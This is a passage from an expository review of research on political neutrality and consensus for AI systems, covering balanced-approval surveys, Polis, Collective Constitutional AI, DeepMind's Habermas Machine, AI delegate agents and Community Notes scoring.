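Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and adapted ten questions about each from Reddit posts. Five models answered as they normally would. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a *balanced* answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

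The 7,434 participants first gave their own position on an issue and then rated one answer about it, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". They identified the more liberal and more conservative side of each issue. Many people take the liberal side on one issue and the conservative side on another, so these sides aren't the same as parties.

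The balanced answers averaged an approval of 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. The table shows the change in approval, in hundredths of the scale, when a balanced answer replaces each model's ordinary one.

| Ordinary answer from | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +4 | −1 |
| Gemini | +6 | 0 |
| GPT | +8 | −3 |
| Grok | +8 | +8 |
| Llama | +9 | −1 |

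Each kind of answer received about 3,700 ratings. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.01 but would rarely produce one of 0.03. The balanced answer therefore has group-average dominance over Grok's. It is better for conservatives than the answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama, and about the same for liberals. It is also better for conservatives than GPT's own ordinary answer, but somewhat worse for liberals.

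The two sides approved of Grok's answers about equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, but both approved of the balanced answers more. Stray and colleagues therefore require more than equal approval in their definition of neutrality, which they call *maximum equal approval*. They first find the Pareto frontier, using each side's average approval, and then pick the answer on it with the smallest gap between the sides. Among the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one met this definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind did so on more than three.

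Results for single issues also show how often another tested answer was better for both sides than a model's ordinary answer. GPT's ordinary answer was on the frontier for 15 issues, so no other tested answer would have pleased both sides more on those. The balanced answer, which was on the frontier for 17 issues, can therefore have dominated GPT's on at most five. Grok's ordinary answer was on the frontier only once. Across all five models, another answer dominated the ordinary one in 54% of cases, compared with about 66% if the two sides' rankings of the eight answers were unrelated.

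These counts are rough because, on a single issue, each side gave each kind of answer only about 93 ratings, so a gap of up to 0.09 could be due to chance. Each score also averages over ten questions, which can hide conflicts over individual questions.

Answers that agree with the reader win only slightly more approval than balanced ones. Answers written from a side's own perspective scored about 0.75 with that side, and the balanced answer fell roughly 8% short of that on each side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". That participant disliked the inclusion of the other side, so a more eloquent paragraph for it would hardly have helped.

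The apparent conflict also depends on the survey question, because people can recognise an answer as fair and still wish it had agreed with them. When participants rated whether an answer was "fair", the balanced answer scored at most 2% below the one that took their side.

In this study, people strongly disliked balanced answers less often than ordinary or one-sided ones. Averaged over seven statements about the answer and the model, 4% of ratings of balanced answers were at or below 0.25, compared with 7% for ordinary answers and 14% for one-sided ones. If five random people each read an answer, the chance that none of them dislikes it this much is 82% for a balanced answer, 70% for an ordinary one and 47% for a one-sided one. With 17 people, the chance for a balanced answer falls to 50%. Nobody rated two answers to the same question, so the study can't show whether any individual preferred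 the balanced one.

Most people found balanced answers acceptable, but only 42% of ratings of these answers were 0.75 or above, so the chance that five random people would all rate one that highly is about 1%. These calculations treat all balanced answers as equally good, and the best ones would do better.

Stray and colleagues found that answers to emotionally or politically charged questions received significantly lower approval ratings than answers to neutral questions on the same issues. But the raters, like most annotators, had not asked the questions themselves.

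### Voting on short statements

Ratings of finished answers don't easily show which parts people accept. Organisers of public consultations often ask people to vote on single sentences instead. Polis, an open-source system that Small and colleagues described in 2021, lets participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software then groups participants by how similarly they vote.

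To find statements with broad support, Polis estimates the level of agreement in each group and multiplies the estimates together. The result is called *group-informed consensus*:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too much. If only one person in a group has voted and that person agrees, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

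Suppose a town has one opinion group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two hypothetical proposals.

| Proposal | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from the centre | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.20 |
| Add a bus lane | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

The score for the ban is 73/82 × 5/22, or 0.20, and for the bus lane it is 57/82 × 15/22, or 0.47. The ban has more supporters, but the bus lane scores higher because most of the smaller group also supports it. Both groups have equal influence, although one is nearly four times the size of the other.

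The score measures approval within groups, so it can be high even when many people object. If 80% of each of two large groups agree, the score is about 0.64, and one person in five still disagrees. With four such groups, the score drops to 0.41 even though the same share of people agree, so scores from consultations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. The score can also miss objections from a minority spread across the groups. If 5% of each group uses wheelchairs and opposes the bus lane because it removes their parking, their votes barely lower the score.

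Votes on separate statements also don't show which proposal each person prefers, so they reveal nothing about dominance.

### A public constitution for a model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis in 2023 to draft a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. They published the results in 2024 as *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

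Polis identified two opinion groups, which agreed on most of the statements but disagreed on those that ranked one value above another. One such statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility before collective welfare. The organisers left both out of the constitution because they kept only statements with support in both groups.

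The organisers then trained one model on the public's constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in a standard test that covers nine characteristics, such as age and disability. So a constitution made from widely supported statements needn't make a model worse. But the comparison didn't test whether members of both opinion groups preferred the new model's answers to particular questions, as dominance would require. And when a user's question involves a conflict between liberty and the common good, the constitution offers no direct guidance, so the model's behaviour depends on the constitution's other principles and the rest of the model's training.

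### Consultations in Kentucky and the Middle East

A much larger vote took place in early 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. Local leaders asked residents what they wanted for the area's future, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped analyse the responses with AI. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on 3,940 statements. At least 80% of voters agreed with each of 2,370 statements, 60% of the total.

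That threshold applies to all the votes on a statement combined, unlike a group-informed consensus score, so it doesn't guarantee support in every opinion group. Participants also chose to take part, and each voted on only a small share of the statements. Still, many of the popular ideas were practical. For example, residents wanted more medical specialists nearby so that fewer patients would have to travel to Nashville.

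Konya and colleagues tested a similar approach in a far more bitter conflict. Their 2025 paper *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* describes a process that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. About 138 people took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers combined group dialogues, language models and *bridging*, which ranks statements by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. (Community Notes on X applies the same idea with a different algorithm.) The participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders. Each statement had the support of at least 84% of the participants on each side.

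Approval of 84% on each side is remarkable given the timing, though not universal. All the participants were Israeli or Palestinian peacebuilders, so it is unknown how many other Israelis and Palestinians would endorse the same text.

### Whether agreement survives trade-offs

One objection to all these votes is that people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. Suppose 80% of residents support a new clinic and 80% support a new park. At least 60% must support both, but if the town can afford only one, those people may split evenly over which to build. This can happen even when both statements are precise, so it is a separate problem from agreement on vague wording.

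The constitution's history supports the objection. Its two opinion groups accepted most of the principles when voting on each separately, but divided over a statement that required a choice between liberty and the common good. OpenAI concedes a similar limit in its own survey, where people judged behaviour in isolation. A participant could favour allowing erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that for some of these disagreements, no single default will satisfy everyone.

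Other evidence suggests that trade-offs don't always prevent agreement. Stray and colleagues tested balanced answers that mentioned trade-offs and gave each side's case on a specific policy, and average approval was almost the same on both sides. Participants who still disagreed about abortion or police funding could often approve of the same description of their disagreement. The Israeli and Palestinian participants also agreed on demands addressed to particular decision-makers, which commit supporters to more than a general wish for peace would.

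Whether people still agree seems to depend on what the text has to do. A model that explains the debate about school vouchers can present both sides' arguments and leave the decision to the reader. When a user asks for an erotic story or a one-sided political advertisement, the model has to write it, refuse, or write something milder, and describing the disagreement instead amounts to refusing. OpenAI found gaps between its participants' views and its Spec on these same subjects.

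Organisers could measure this conflict by asking people to make trade-offs. Bowling Green's residents could divide a fixed budget among the 2,370 popular ideas, and participants in a survey like OpenAI's could rank complete policies for a model, each listed with its likely benefits and harms. The individual rankings would show whether any policy is better than the present one by some participants' standards and worse by no one's. If none is, they would show who would lose under each alternative.

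## Experiments with models that write consensus statements

Surveys and votes can only test existing texts, so they may miss an unwritten one that everyone would accept. To look for such texts, several research teams have had language models write *consensus statements*, which all members of a group with different opinions should be able to endorse. The people who supplied the opinions then judge the statements.

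### How the systems work

The two best-known systems come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described the first. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented its successor in the journal Science. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on reasoned discussion. Both systems follow roughly the same steps:

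1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph about a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts a set of statements. The 2022 system drafted 16.
3. A reward model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft.
4. A rule combines the predictions and picks a draft. The 2022 system used a welfare function, usually the mean, while the Habermas Machine holds a simulated election.
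5. The group judges the result. With the Habermas Machine, members also write critiques, the model revises the statement, and everyone chooses between the old version and the new one.

An ordinary reward model assigns each answer a single score for everybody. The reward model in step 3 also takes as input what a particular person wrote, so it can predict that a draft will please four members of a group and annoy the fifth. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently.

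The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated as well written, whether or not people agreed with them. Keeping only the popular statements would have given the reward model drafts with a narrower range of positions to choose from.

The simulated election converts the predicted scores into rankings and picks a winner with a voting rule called the Schulze method. This rule compares the drafts in pairs and can choose a winner even when the majority preferences form a cycle. Unlike the knockout between drafts P, Q and R, it never picks a draft that everyone ranks below the same other draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a later assessment by members of the same team, adds that the earlier welfare functions, which compare strength of preference between people, may reward exaggeration.

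### Acceptance in divided groups

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them into 746 groups. Before writing anything, each person rated a blunt position, such as "The government should increase taxes on the rich", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each round put one question to one group, and it counted as divisive if at least one person agreed with the position and at least one disagreed. That was true of 50.6% of rounds on topics that resembled the training questions and 37.1% of rounds on new topics, where the groups had four members instead of five. If five people had each tossed a coin to agree or disagree, they would have split 94% of the time, so these groups already agreed a good deal before the model wrote anything.

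On 40.8% of the divisive rounds (interval 35.4% to 46.2%), the system produced a statement with which everybody at least somewhat agreed. This is universal acceptance with a threshold of 5 out of 7, but it was easier to achieve than it sounds. Each group saw two statements from the system and one success was enough, so a single statement succeeded between 20% and 41% of the time. The formula for agreement also ignores neutral ratings, so an undecided member may not have counted against a statement. Finally, participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped people whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent, about 31% of participants in the evaluations. If the count leaves them out, "everybody" usually meant three or four members of a group of five.

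If each person accepts any given statement with probability 75%, independently of the others, there is a 42% chance that at least one of two statements is acceptable to all five people in a group.

| System | Divisive rounds in which everyone accepted a statement | Statements less divisive than the original position |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| Same trained model, without choosing among drafts | 31.9% | 58.8% |
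| Untrained model, prompted with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Untrained model, prompted without examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |

The untrained model satisfied everyone in about a third of the divisive rounds, so most of the acceptance came from simply asking for a shared statement. Choosing the best of 16 drafts added about nine percentage points, though the intervals for the two rates barely overlap.

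The researchers also compared win rates, the share of rounds in which a group rated one system's statements above another's, leaving out ties. The full system beat the untrained model on the group's mean rating more than 70% of the time, and in a separate test with 224 people it did so 80% and 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its lead over the trained model without selection was narrower. It also beat every alternative on the group's minimum rating, although it picked drafts by their predicted mean, so it didn't generally become more popular by making the least satisfied member less satisfied. A statement with a higher minimum rating still isn't necessarily better for everyone, because other members may like it less.

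One round from the paper contains both dominance and conflict. Four people discussed whether the government should ban smoking in the home. Participant 3 wanted smoking banned everywhere, and the other three opposed a ban at home.

| Statement | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places but not at home (full system) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
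| Ban it at home if children are present (trained model without selection) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban it at home (untrained model with examples) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

All four people preferred the first statement to the second, so the first dominates the second. Neither participant 1 nor participant 4 agreed with the second statement, although it looks like the more natural compromise and both had written that people shouldn't smoke around children. The first statement doesn't dominate the third, because participant 3 much preferred the third. Better wording is unlikely to remove that conflict, since the two sides want different laws.

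The statements responded to the particular group's views and weren't just pleasant prose that anyone would like. For some drafts, the researchers secretly withheld one or two people's paragraphs from the model. Those people rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did (interval 0.21 to 0.73), but they rated the quality of the writing about the same.

In another test, participants compared the system's statements with opinions written by other members of their group. They preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on new topics. The opinions were fairly easy to beat, because members had written them to express their own views, not to win anyone over.

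### Choosing drafts by the mean or the minimum

To test whether the choice of welfare function matters, Bakker and colleagues had the same system select drafts by the mean, the product and the minimum. None of the functions did best on its own measure, although each should have. The only statistically significant difference was that drafts picked by the mean had higher minimum ratings than drafts picked by the minimum.

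Swapping the functions in this system made no detectable difference to people's ratings. This null result doesn't make the functions equivalent, because by definition they rank an even answer and an uneven one differently.

The similarity of the drafts may be one reason. One model wrote all 16 from the same paragraphs. If none of them would have suited the dissenter much better than the rest, selecting by the minimum could not have produced a meaningfully different result. The researchers similarly suggest that selecting by the mean already raised the minimum, and that the functions therefore favoured much the same texts.

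Errors in the reward model could also produce this result. Suppose its prediction for each of five people has an independent random error of about one point. These errors partly cancel in the mean, which is off by about 0.45 points. But if one person is clearly the least satisfied, the predicted minimum is just the prediction for that person, with the full one-point error. If several people are about equally dissatisfied, the predicted minimum tends to come from someone whose satisfaction the model has underestimated. A system that picks by the predicted minimum can therefore be worse at raising the actual minimum than one that picks by the predicted mean.

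A better test would require a choice between drafts, such as one that four people love and the fifth dislikes and one that all five find fairly good. It would also use the participants' own ratings to select the winner, since predicted ratings might obscure the difference.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments, with 5,734 participants in Britain. The groups had up to five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. Some participants acted as mediators and wrote group statements. People preferred the AI's statements to the human mediators' by 56% to 44%. The AI also wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

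A 56% preference is far from dominance. If five people each independently prefer the AI's text with probability 0.56, all five will prefer it only about 5.5% of the time. If their tastes overlap substantially (a correlation of 0.5 in the bell-curve model), the figure rises to about 22%. Either way, most groups of five would include somebody who preferred the human mediator's text. The researchers see the machine's main promise in its speed, fairness and ability to handle more people, and put less weight on whether it beats human mediators.

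Participants preferred the statements revised using their critiques over the first drafts, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the gain remained after they accounted for the extra time and effort people had spent. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. This may be because people who already like a statement have fewer objections to raise. Giving the minority extra weight brings a statement closer to universal acceptance, but a member of the majority could fairly complain that the minority had more than its share of influence.

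Both systems used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Current models write far better, so these success rates are dated and 40.8% is not an upper limit. Specialised training did matter at the time, as the Chinchilla-based reward model predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model without this training.

### Accepting a text and changing one's mind

People can accept a consensus statement without changing their opinion on the question, and the 40.8% in the 2022 study measures only acceptance. In the Habermas Machine experiments, some people did change their minds. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that groups were less divided on the issue afterwards, and that in a demographically representative British sample, different groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics.

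These are different achievements. A better statement adds an option and leaves people's preferences as they were, which is the situation that dominance describes. A change of mind alters the preferences, so a text that someone disliked at the start may suit the whole group at the end. Whether that is welcome depends on the cause. A person may have met a good argument, or may just want to fit in. (Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.)

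People also change their minds by talking to each other, so researchers need a comparison group before they can credit an AI with the change. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy by text chat, such as work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). Before the chat, some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, but didn't argue for a side. For comparison, others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

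A language model then scored the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference. The benefit appeared mostly in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. Solitary writing had no detectable effect.

Yet people changed their opinions by almost the same amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had used the chatbot made more of that change before the discussion, and the others caught up during it. The distance between the most extreme members of a group also narrowed in every condition, by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.37 after the video. The narrowing within each condition was clear, but the differences between conditions could be due to chance. Preparing with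 an AI seems to improve how people argue more reliably than it increases how much they agree afterward.

### Agents that take part on people's behalf

Writing opinions and critiques takes time, so some researchers delegate the work to AI agents. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose consensus statements and rank all the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

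Agreement among agents is informative only if the agents represent their users, and there are signs that they often don't. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, so some of the agreement may come from the underlying models.

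Users can correct what their agents write, but only 8 of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have read it.

Low and colleagues also tested whether a statement can represent a group and still be specific enough to act on. They generated statements in ten ways for each of ten discussions. Two judges, a GPT model and a Claude model, estimated whether each agent would prefer each statement to a baseline that one model had written directly from the opinions. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 to 5.

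| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that the two aims conflict, because a text that names who must do what by when gives people something to reject. The conflict is severe by the GPT judge's scores, but by the Claude judge's, asking for specifics nearly doubled the actionability score and lowered support by only six percentage points. The size of the trade-off remains unclear because the study covered so few discussions, the users themselves gave no ratings, and the two judges' scores differed so much.

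Simulating people can also distort how much they appear to agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each group, Shao created a matching group of AI agents and gave each agent one participant's pre-discussion answer.

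In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, all members gave the same final answer in 51.1% of the human groups, compared with 85.2% of the groups simulated with a model in its chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Across all the human groups, the rate ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how one counts people who stayed silent or never updated their answer, but the simulated groups agreed more by every measure.

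Agreement also didn't guarantee accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words so that the agents couldn't rely on the familiar solution. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A small test on a question with no correct answer had the opposite result. Shao simulated 20 students who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring in five classroom groups, and the agents kept their initial opinions more than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to doubt that any fixed correction would turn simulated agreement into a good estimate of human agreement.

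### Objections to the experiments

Unanimity is easier to reach in groups of four or five than in larger groups. In the earlier illustration, the chance that everyone accepts the same statement, given two to choose from, would fall from 42% for five people to 0.6% for 20. Real opinions overlap, so the fall would be smaller, but a larger group is still more likely to include someone who objects.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would settle on a statement. The system would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally the ten results into one. People could inspect the text at each stage, whereas it is hard to check whether a single text is faithful to 1,000 paragraphs. But the later stages work from compromises rather than people's own words. If 90% of people accepted the result of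 each stage, independently of whether they accepted the others, only 73% would accept all three. The researchers say the idea still needs testing.

The choice of questions also made agreement easier. Bakker and colleagues used a model to expand 152 handwritten questions to 3,500, then removed those they considered likely to attract extremist views or discriminatory language, which left 2,922. The remaining questions still divided many groups, and the system still outperformed the alternatives on unfamiliar topics. The Habermas Machine results also held up in a demographically representative British sample. The acceptance rates are evidence about ordinary policy disputes, but they may overstate how often people would agree in bitter ones. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' joint statements show that agreement is possible even in bitter disputes, at least among people committed to looking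 for it.

A statement can also win approval by saying very little. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that seeking approval from large groups might produce "short, bland statements". Popular statements needn't be bland, however. The one in the smoking example plainly rejected a ban on smoking at home, and three of the four people agreed with it.

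Researchers can discourage blandness by scoring specificity separately from approval. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring local or foreign workers. A model predicted how much 90 previously interviewed people would support each draft. The researchers judged the drafts on how specific they were, how well they justified their proposals and whether they acknowledged other perspectives. Students who could hear interviewees explain their views acknowledged other perspectives better than students who saw only the predicted support.

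The model's predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, all five predictions for a group of five would be right only 37% of the time, so predicting that everyone will accept a text can't replace asking them.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a more basic objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that people who write to a machine in isolation aren't deliberating at all. In his view, deliberation should build trust, respect and empathy between opponents, and the Habermas Machine study didn't measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed. A compromise in wording could leave the underlying tensions untouched.

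Sætra's objection has a partial answer, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often said that they had learned about other viewpoints. Li and colleagues measured empathy directly. Both before and after the discussion, people who had used the chatbot felt slightly more empathy towards their opponents than people who had reflected alone, but after the discussion they no longer differed reliably from people who had watched the video. The participants in this study also talked to each other, so the result fits Sætra's own view that AI should support human discussion and not replace it.

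A group that agrees on a statement also still has to make a decision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept this and present the machine's output as material for a later vote or negotiation. Sometimes the most useful text may record both where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. Once a decision depends on the outcome, people also have a reason to misstate their opinions, and the machine treats their stated opinions as sincere.

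Their essay opens with the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. The rules of the early 2000s drew objections, including that they might treat elderly patients unfairly. As with the "fair share" for parks, a statement that kidneys should go to patients "fairly" might have pleased everyone but left the decision open. Patients, experts and advocates spent 20 years working through the trade-offs and arrived at a formula with ten variables, which medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised.

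## Community Notes as a running test of agreement across viewpoints

On the social network X, a much larger crowd tests short texts for agreement every day. Volunteers write notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system, called Community Notes, began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to the updated figures in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

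### How a note reaches the public

New contributors can only rate notes at first. They can also write notes once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025). A typical note says what is wrong or missing in a post and links to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language.

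An algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses: *helpful*, *not helpful*, or *needs more ratings*. Helpful notes appear under the post for every user, and the rest stay hidden. Most statuses become final after two weeks. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own staff have also been able to run AI systems that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and only people can rate them.

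Early on, Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under such a rule, a large group of like-minded raters can push through any note it likes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which uses a technique called *matrix factorization* to predict every rating from a few numbers:

predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

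A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean μ reflects how readily people rate notes helpful, and the rater's intercept *i*ᵤ reflects how generous that rater is. The viewpoint factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on the same line. Their product, *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ, raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept *i*ₙ is the approval these terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to be labeled helpful and −0.08 or less to be labeled not helpful.

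The software finds the positions that best reproduce past ratings, without being given anyone's political leaning. In practice, negative values correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. Unlike Polis, which sorts people into groups, Community Notes places them along a continuous line.

The software fits all these numbers by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint number. This fivefold difference favours explaining approval by viewpoint rather than by the note's own appeal, so a note gets a high intercept only when viewpoint can't account for its ratings.

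Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters sit at −1 and right-leaning ones at +1. Minimising the errors and penalties for three hypothetical notes gives these scores:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Q | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.54 |
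| R | 16 of 16 | Nobody rated it | 100% | 0.13 |

Only Q passes 0.40, although it has the lowest approval. P's ratings split perfectly by viewpoint. R might be an excellent note, but its ratings would look the same if it were merely partisan, and in the lowest-penalty fit, viewpoint accounts for five sixths of its approval. A few helpful ratings from the right would raise R's score sharply.

Q is still some way from universal acceptance, because a quarter of the raters on each side reject it. In this example, a note that both sides like equally needs only about 60% approval from each. The score is also roughly the midpoint between the two sides, so a note that pleased everyone on the left and 20% of the right would come out at about 0.40 as well. Polis's formula, which multiplies the groups' approval, would rank that lopsided note well below the even one. (The live system is more complicated.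 The 2022 version discarded about half the raters for poor track records, and X has since added variants for particular regions, languages and topics.)

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats found the notes it selected about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by simpler rules, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The algorithm therefore had group-average dominance over the simpler rules. In a later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, though these notes had to meet a lower bar than the one for public display. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between the parties.

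### Why most notes reach no verdict

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, examined notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a verdict. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, they report that 10.4% of these notes were judged helpful, 9.0% were judged not helpful, and about 81% had no verdict. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted notes of all kinds, including those with hardly any ratings, and found that 9.4% were judged helpful and 87.1% needed more ratings.

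People with different views may be able to agree on more than one note in ten, because many notes fall short for reasons other than disagreement. A note effectively needs ten ratings to become helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Contributors choose what to rate, so a note on an obscure post may never get enough ratings. The 10.4% figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, but even ten ratings may come mostly from one side, as with note R.

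Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, provide figures that show how much the number of ratings matters. They studied posts that many users had flagged as misleading. On these posts, 20.9% of human notes with at least ten ratings became helpful, 27.0% of those with at least 30, and 28.8% of those with at least 50. In the last group, another 4.4% became not helpful, which leaves two thirds without a verdict despite plenty of ratings. (Popular notes may also attract more ratings, so extra ratings alone might not raise the success rate this much.)

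Many notes are also poorly written. When raters in the same study criticised a human note, they said it missed key points in 44% of cases, contained opinion or speculation in 32%, and was argumentative or biased in 28%. A better draft could fix all these problems. But in 26% of cases, raters said that the post didn't need a note, and no rewording would satisfy someone who thinks that. Some contributors write notes to argue that a post needs no note.

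The threshold is deliberately strict because Wojcik and colleagues considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. "Needs more ratings" can therefore describe either a note that most people on both sides like, but by too small a margin to meet the threshold, or one that splits raters in half. The statuses don't distinguish these cases, although the underlying ratings do.

The share of notes that reach "helpful" status also varies by language, and political conflict alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Stewart and colleagues examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that 7.8% of English notes reached that status, compared with 5.8% of Polish notes and 24.3% of Serbian ones. X applies different versions of the algorithm to newer and smaller communities, which makes these rates hard to compare.

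The evidence of real conflict is better on particular subjects. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. People who all value accuracy may still disagree about whether a post is misleading, whether the correction is fair and whether it matters.

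The share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Raters may have become more divided, or writers may be proposing weaker notes or more notes than raters can handle. But Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and they credit AI writers for the increase.

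### What AI writers added

Miller and colleagues built the *Community Writer*, the largest AI writer on the platform. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because another model checks each note's ratings every minute and can delete a note that is doing badly after as few as three ratings.

AI and human writers often cover different posts, so a 52% share doesn't show that people prefer the AI's notes to human ones. Of the posts with a note rated helpful, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. In another 11%, an AI had proposed a note but only a human one was rated helpful. Miller and colleagues think that when a post had only AI notes, people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts may not have interested any human writer.

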